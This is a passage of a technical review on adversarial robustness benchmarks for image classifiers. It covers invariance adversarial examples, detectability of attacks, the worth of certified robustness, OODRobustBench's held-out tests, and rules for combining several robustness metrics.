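Harmless changes can be much larger than a small shift. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which geometric masks partly covered photographs from ten classes. Six people labelled more than 93% of them correctly at every level of difficulty, but some networks' accuracy dropped sharply from the easy level onwards.

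On images less like the test images, robustness scores may be a poor guide to whether a network classifies images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two robust ImageNet classifiers to confident but conflicting answers. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. The four classifiers used to make the pictures each agreed with people about 50% of the time. The design guarantees an average of 50%, since exactly one of the two classifiers can agree with any given person, but individual classifiers could have scored well above or below that. None did clearly better than the others.

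The better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with participants significantly more often, though 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

### A valid certificate for the wrong answer

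Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance adversarial examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because it was the only dataset on which researchers had achieved strong robustness at large radii. Its pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 an attacker can raise any black pixel to 0.4 and lower any white one to 0.6.

The researchers wrote a program that took a digit, found the closest training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and used that image as a guide for altering the original. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that kept each change within the norm ball. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. At a radius of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher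 on 88%. At 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%.

They then tested a network from the work that introduced CROWN-IBP, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing. The proof was correct and the network kept its answers constant as promised, but the digits in the images had changed.

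A network with no defence did better, giving the new label for 33% of the program's successful images at 0.3, while an adversarially trained network never gave it. The comparison used only about 21 images, but in a larger series of networks, training against a larger radius also reduced agreement with people.

The ordinary test set doesn't expose this fault, and Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain why. Suppose the true class depends on one quantity, which is either −0.5 or 0.5, and that in the dataset a second quantity, either −1 or 1, nearly always matches the class too. A classifier that uses only the second quantity gets nearly all the test examples right and withstands any change smaller than 1. But changing the first quantity by slightly more than 0.5 can change the true class without changing the classifier's prediction. A benchmark that rewards robustness at large radii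 therefore scores this classifier above one that uses the first quantity. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped somewhat, but the labels from networks trained that way for large radii still matched people's less often than an undefended network's did.

The problem is much smaller at the radii common on CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.4 is 102/255, nearly 13 times 8/255, the larger of the two common ℓ∞ radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the best available estimate of the share is the 7.3% from the human study, and at 2/255 it is presumably far lower. Invariance errors therefore can't explain much of the certified accuracy reported on CIFAR-10 so far, but they would matter more if researchers moved to larger radii as scores improved.

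### Are the changes too easy to detect?

Another objection is that the 8/255 ball is too large because the attacks are conspicuous. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network in six ways and trained simple detectors to spot the attacked images. The detectors split an image, or the network's internal response to it, into coarse and fine patterns, and used the strength of each pattern to classify the image as altered or unaltered.

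AutoAttack fooled the network every time, but only 0% to 7% of its images went undetected, depending on the detector. With DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label, 46% to 55% went undetected. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong and that optimising for it might hold back more practical defences.

People can often see changes of this size as well. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. The participants noticed over 80% of the changes at 8/255 and missed most of those at 1/255. But they had just seen examples of altered images and were looking for changes, and the photographs were 224 pixels across, compared with 32 for CIFAR-10 images.

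The main reply is that an attacker can attack the detector too. AutoAttack wasn't designed to evade detection, so this was not an adaptive attack. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten published detection methods by designing attacks with the detectors in mind.

Florian Tramèr later showed that reliable detection would be nearly as hard as robust classification. Suppose a detector accepts unaltered images and rejects every image within 8/255 of them that the classifier gets wrong. If someone alters an image by up to 4/255, a defender can search everything within 4/255 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts. The search will succeed because the original is in range. Any image it finds is within 8/255 of the original, so the classifier must label it correctly. This turns a detector that works at 8/255 into a classifier that is robust at 4/255, though the search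 would take an impossible amount of computation.

The choice of network also limits what the experiment shows. Tiny changes to an image can fool an undefended network, which is why DeepFool's changes were so hard to detect. Fooling a robust network requires larger changes, and Lorenz and colleagues tested none of the robust networks that the leaderboard ranks.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites their argument as one reason for basing its main results on two simpler attacks, FGSM and PGD. But on CIFAR-10, the detectors caught FGSM and PGD about as easily as AutoAttack, so detectability is no reason to prefer them. The paper's other reason was that AutoAttack reduced nearly all non-robust models to below 10% accuracy, leaving little to compare.

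Lorenz and colleagues also argue that CIFAR-10 results don't carry over to higher resolutions. When they enlarged ImageNet pictures from 32 to 64 pixels, the share of AutoAttack images that escaped one detector fell from 11% to 4%, while the share for DeepFool stayed near 50%. This is evidence that detection gets easier with resolution, but it doesn't directly show whether a defence that ranks well on CIFAR-10 also ranks well on larger images. In the comparison of Lipschitz networks, the ranking at 36/255 was the same on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

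### What a certificate is worth

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure and may even do harm. Their strongest point is that a deployed system can issue a certificate for a wrong answer or an attacked image. On a test set, researchers know the true labels and can discount certificates for wrong answers. In deployment, nobody supplies the true label, and someone may have altered the image before the system receives it.

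They also warn that an attacker who can see the certified radii knows where not to look for adversarial examples, and that a certificate for one norm may offer little protection under another. By their conversion rule, an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of only up to about 0.65/255. They fear "security theater", in which users who hear the word "guarantee" neglect other precautions. They accept that certificates give partial protection, but expect false confidence to be the more likely result. They support this prediction about users' behavior mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees.

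The point about attacked images is weaker than it appears. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog by an ℓ2 distance of 30/255, and the system labels the result "cat" with a certified radius of 36/255. The original picture lies inside that certified ball, so the system would have labelled it "cat" even before the attack. If an attack does change the label, the certified ball around the altered image cannot contain the original. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit, but they object that real attackers need not keep to one.

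Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), some of whom develop Lipschitz networks, defend certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They regard robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical models, because a network that fails on changes nobody can see is unlikely to be safe against an attacker with more freedom. They also argue that certificates end the cycle in which one group publishes a defence and another breaks it, and that accuracy, robustness and provability may not be fundamentally in conflict.

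The minimum-requirement argument works only if every image in the ball keeps its true label. This assumption is nearly always safe at a radius of 2/255, but it fails for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and for many MNIST digits at 0.4. The argument is therefore strongest at small radii, where a certificate also rules out the fewest attacks.

Some researchers defend the norm ball as a toy problem worth solving first because it is precise. Anyone can check whether an attack stayed within 8/255, which is how Fort found the error in the re-evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere. A rule such as "any change a person would consider harmless" would leave both sides arguing over each image, and the proof by Tramèr and colleagues implies that nobody can write that rule exactly without solving image classification. The toy problem is also far from solved. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in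 the comparisons of certified training was about 40%, which leaves a gap much larger than invalid images could explain.

A precise problem doesn't ensure a solution that is useful elsewhere, though. Researchers could solve the toy problem with methods that exploit the shape of the ball, as the classifier in the two-quantity example does, and those methods might not help against a rotated picture.

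## Held-out conditions and several metrics as remedies

Testing defences under conditions that nobody optimised for can show whether researchers have been fitting them to the norm ball. If the models with the best standard CIFAR-10 scores also do best under these conditions, the standard score has been a useful guide to robustness in general. Several groups have run versions of this test and found that the ranking mostly holds when the images change and the type of attack stays the same, but often does not hold when the type of attack changes.

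### Hundreds of models on new images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models in *OODRobustBench*, 396 of which were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. They took 187 of the 706 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves.

They attacked each CIFAR-10 model on 19 kinds of images that differ systematically from the training set. Four were new sets of pictures, made up of CIFAR-10.1, another replica of the test set, shrunken ImageNet photographs, and artistic renditions. The other 15 were corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. They also ran six unseen attacks on the original test images. Two of these limit the norm of the perturbation, one with a larger ℓ∞ radius of 12/255 and one with the ℓ2 norm. Of the other four, ReColor changes colours, StAdv moves pixels slightly, and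 PPGD and LPA keep the image close to the original under a learned measure of visual similarity.

The table shows accuracy under attack for seven of the ℓ∞ models. The last column ranks them by the average of their shifted-image and unseen-attack scores.

| Model | Standard | Shifted images | Unseen attacks | Standard rank | Held-out rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, larger | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
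| AS | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
| DKL | 67.7% | 42.4% | 35.4% | 3 | 4 |
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| HE | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 76 | 99 |
| FBF | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 111 | 112 |

The standard score predicts the score on shifted images well. For most shifts, a linear fit to the standard scores explained more than 90% of the variation in the shifted scores (R² above 0.9). Croce and colleagues had seen the same trend with 39 models and three shifts. Between FBF and BDM, each extra point of standard robustness came with about 0.7 points on shifted images.

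The CIFAR-10.1 result also helps fill a gap in the evidence on test-set reuse, because earlier comparisons on new images covered only clean accuracy. For pairs of robust models, the rate of agreement on attacked CIFAR-10 images predicted the rate on attacked CIFAR-10.1 images almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). If designs had gradually come to fit the original test images, this relationship should have been noisier.

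Clean accuracy can't replace the standard score here. *OODRobustBench* found no clear relation between clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and robustness on shifted versions of the dataset. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which found linear trends in clean accuracy under many natural shifts, similarly notes that ordinary classifiers have almost no ℓ∞ robustness, however accurate they are.

### Where the prediction fails

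The relation was weak for artistic renditions, noise, fog and contrast, and weaker still when Li and colleagues left out the worst models. A trend across models that score from 43% to 71% doesn't show which of two models with similar scores is better. For example, the models ranked third to seventh have standard scores between 66.0% and 67.7%, but on shifted images they all score between 42.3% and 42.7%, in a different order.

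The HAT network fell from 22nd to 57th because it lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. The standard test did not reveal this weakness. Three other networks trained with the same method did not have it, so the cause was probably something in that one training run.

Li and colleagues conclude that progress on the standard score brings diminishing returns, because BDM loses about 31 points under the held-out conditions and FBF only 18. But BDM starts from a higher standard score and keeps 57% of it, while FBF keeps 58%, so in proportion the leading model transfers about as well as the weakest one. A large part of the loss is also unrelated to attacks, since BDM's clean accuracy falls from 93.2% to 76.0% on the shifted images.

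Another possible exception is reliance on misleading cues, such as a background that usually appears with one species of bird. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversarial training makes networks rely on such cues. A theoretical analysis, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), finds that the effect depends on how strongly the cue correlates with the label and how easily each feature separates the classes. None of the 19 CIFAR-10 shifts isolates this effect, so a high R² on them doesn't rule it out.

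### Unseen attacks

The standard score also predicts robustness to other norm balls, with an R² above 0.7 in every setting Li and colleagues tried. It predicts robustness to ReColor well, but for StAdv and LPA the R² on CIFAR-10 was close to zero.

How much a gain in the standard score carries over to held-out conditions also depends on how the gain was made. Adding generated images to one large network's training set raised its standard score by 9.0 points, its score on shifted images by 6.9 and its score on unseen attacks by 4.3. In another series, enlarging the network from 36 million to 415 million parameters raised the standard score from 60.9% to 64.8%, but the score on unseen attacks rose only from 33.6% to 33.9%. A leaderboard based on the standard score does not show this difference.

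Against unseen attacks, HE scored 16 points higher than its standard score predicted, and AS scored 9 points higher. Li and colleagues call such methods promising but don't investigate individual outliers. They ran the same attacks on every model, so some of the difference could come from attacks that work poorly on those two networks. Checking this would require an adaptive attack.

The clearest example of the standard score rising while wider robustness falls comes from varying training strength. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks of the same architecture against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing size on 100 ImageNet classes. They tested these networks against six other kinds of attack, including warping and simulated fog and snow. For each attack, they added up a network's accuracy at six strengths and expressed the total as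 a percentage of the total for networks trained against that attack, so a score of 100 means the network did equally well.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unseen-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

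Up to 4/255, the ℓ∞ score and the score on unseen attacks rise together. From 4/255 to 8/255, the ℓ∞ score gains 10 points while the unseen-attack score doesn't change, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law. From 8/255 to 16/255, the ℓ∞ score gains another 6.5 points while the unseen-attack score falls by 4.7, which is the strong form. A developer looking only at the ℓ∞ score would choose 16/255. Training against ℓ2 attacks did better on unseen attacks, scoring 50.7, with an ℓ∞ score of 79.6.

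In a 2023 revision under the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the set to 19 attacks and used eight of them for scoring. They describe norm-ball robustness as correlated with unseen robustness but distinct from it. One large ImageNet network with no adversarial training had 0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 but averaged 19.2% under the eight scoring attacks. A smaller network with ℓ∞ adversarial training had 38.9% and 10.0%, respectively. This shows that the two scores can rank a pair of models in opposite ways, although it isn't a fair test of adversarial training because the networks also differ in size, design and training data.

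The CIFAR-10 results are more encouraging. Ordinary ℓ∞ training at 8/255 gave 41.4% accuracy under the eight attacks. Adding PixMix, which augments the training images, raised this to 47.4% and increased clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% under the attacks, so most of the robustness still came from adversarial training within a norm ball.

### Certified training on corrupted images

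Those experiments concern accuracy under attack. For certified training, Mao and colleagues tested the CTBench networks without an attacker, using MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10-C, which does the same for CIFAR-10. They divided each network's accuracy on the corrupted images by its accuracy on the clean ones.

Certified training did much better than ordinary training on blur, noise and pixelation, but much worse on changes of brightness and contrast. Mao and colleagues explain that certified training protects only the immediate neighbourhood of each image. Noise and blur leave an image close to the original, while a change of brightness shifts every pixel in the same direction and moves the image far outside that neighbourhood. On MNIST-C, the ranking by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with the ranking on corrupted images. They describe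 the CIFAR-10-C results as consistent with this, but present them in a plot without printed values.

The missing correlation is weaker evidence against certified accuracy than it seems. At the larger MNIST radius, all six certified training methods scored between 93.64% and 93.95%, so their order is largely chance and can predict little.

Dividing by clean accuracy also inflates the scores of networks with low clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, IBP training at 8/255 gives 48.5% clean accuracy, and ordinary training gives 91.3%. Suppose the IBP network kept 95% of its accuracy under some corruption and the ordinary one kept 75%. The IBP network would have the better ratio, but it would classify only 46% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 68% for the ordinary network. For someone who has to use the classifier in bad weather, accuracy on the corrupted images matters more than the ratio.

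### Three ways to combine scores

If no single score covers everything, researchers can report several, but they then need a rule for choosing the best model. A weighted sum multiplies each score by its importance and adds the results. A worst-case rule ranks models by their lowest score. Under dominance, the rule behind Pareto fronts, a model is best only if it does at least as well as every rival on every score and beats each rival on at least one.

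Here are three made-up models, with their accuracy under attack in three conditions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 70% | 62% | 56% |
| Shifted images | 40% | 46% | 38% |
| Unseen attacks | 30% | 34% | 44% |
| Sum, equal weights | 46.7 | **47.3** | 46.0 |
| Sum, 60% on the standard attack | **56.0** | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| Sum, 60% on unseen attacks | 40.0 | 42.0 | **45.2** |
| Worst case | 30 | 34 | **38** |

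In the second and third sums, the remaining 40% is split equally. Each model wins under one set of weights. No model dominates, because each leads in one condition.

HE's third place in *OODRobustBench* depends on how the benchmark weights its tests. Shifted images and unseen attacks each count for half the total. There are only six unseen attacks, so each one counts five times as much as a corruption. Among the 20 ℓ∞ models in the paper's main table, HE is 17th on shifted images and second on unseen attacks. If shifted images had three-quarters of the weight, HE would drop to 13th.

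Dominance works better on these real models than on the made-up ones. AS beats 18 of the other 19 models on all three measures: the standard score, shifted images and unseen attacks. The exception is BDM, which beats AS on the first two. This reduces 20 candidates to two without anyone having to choose weights. But AS leads HE by only half a point on unseen attacks, and that lead might not hold if the test were repeated.

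The worst-case rule suits security because an attacker will look for the weakest point, but the hardest condition in the benchmark can determine the whole ranking. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranked 16 CIFAR-10 models by average and by worst case over nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It compared each model's accuracy with that of a small network trained against the attack in question. The best average was 67.76% of the small networks' accuracy, and the best worst case was 3.30%. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked only fourth, fifth and sixth by average.

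Dai and colleagues also found that longer training raised the average and lowered the worst case. One type of attack, which warps the image, caused the whole decline, and the worst case for each of the other types improved. If they had left that type out, the worst-case rule would have favoured longer training.

### More measures, more ways to win

Suppose 20 models are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. Each model has a 5% chance of coming first on any one measure. With three independent measures, its chance of coming first on at least one is 14%, and with 15, the number of corruptions in MNIST-C, it is 54%. Real measures are correlated, so the true figures are lower, but a developer with a long list of results will usually find a favorable one to highlight in the abstract.

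Dominance is much harder to achieve by luck. If two models are equally good, one of them leads the other on all three independent measures a quarter of the time, and on all ten about once in 500 times. But requiring dominance also rules out a real improvement with one small weakness.

Fixing the measures and weights before anyone sees the results removes most of the problem. It works better if the benchmark's host fixes them, because a developer can pick measures in advance that suit a method's known strengths. But if the weights are published, developers can tune their models to them. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) averages the parameters of networks trained against different norms, and changing the proportions smoothly trades robustness to one norm for robustness to another. A developer could use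 the same technique to find the mixture that scores highest under the published formula.

### When the remedy becomes the target

A condition stops being held out once developers train or tune on it. Several defences in *OODRobustBench* were trained on attacks that the benchmark classifies as unseen. One of them, trained on StAdv, ReColor and two norm-ball attacks, scored 30.2% on the four attacks outside the norm balls, compared with 19.1% for a plain ℓ∞ model. Li and colleagues note that part of the improvement comes from this overlap. The defence's standard score was 25.6%, about half the plain model's 49.4%.

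Selecting models on one such measure can favor a model with little adversarial robustness, as RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corrupted images shows. The first-place model, CARD-Deck, correctly classified 83.5% of the corrupted images without an attack, but only 1.0% of the original images under the standard attack.

So far, benchmarks have mainly relied on asking developers not to train on the attacks used for scoring. Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six scoring attacks, and Kaufmann and colleagues supply eleven separate attacks for tuning. *MultiRobustBench* lists the share of its attacks used to train each entry, which was 8.84% for the entry with the highest average score. But developers can avoid training on the public attacks and still select designs by their scores on them.

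Keeping some conditions secret makes this kind of selection harder, but every score the host returns still reveals a little about them, as with a hidden test set. Secrecy also makes the host's mistakes harder to catch. Fort could not have found the error in the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere if that attack had been secret.

Rotating the secret conditions is a reasonable compromise. The host uses one set for a round, then publishes it so others can check it and brings in a new secret set. Scores from different rounds aren't comparable unless the host reruns the old models, which takes a lot of computation. *OODRobustBench* requires 80 attack runs per model, and it replaces AutoAttack with an attack about 32 times faster to make that feasible.

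Outside re-evaluation and rotation both depend on developers releasing their trained networks. Li and colleagues could include 187 published models because the networks were available, and anyone can test a new corruption on the networks that Mao and colleagues have released. Developers also can't have tuned a released network against an attack invented later, so old checkpoints provide a baseline for measuring how much less informative a public benchmark has become. If newer models beat the old ones by much more on the published conditions than on new conditions of the same kind, developers have been fitting the benchmark. Recht and colleagues used this design to test for overfitting to the CIFAR-10 images, and it would work equally well for a list of attacks.
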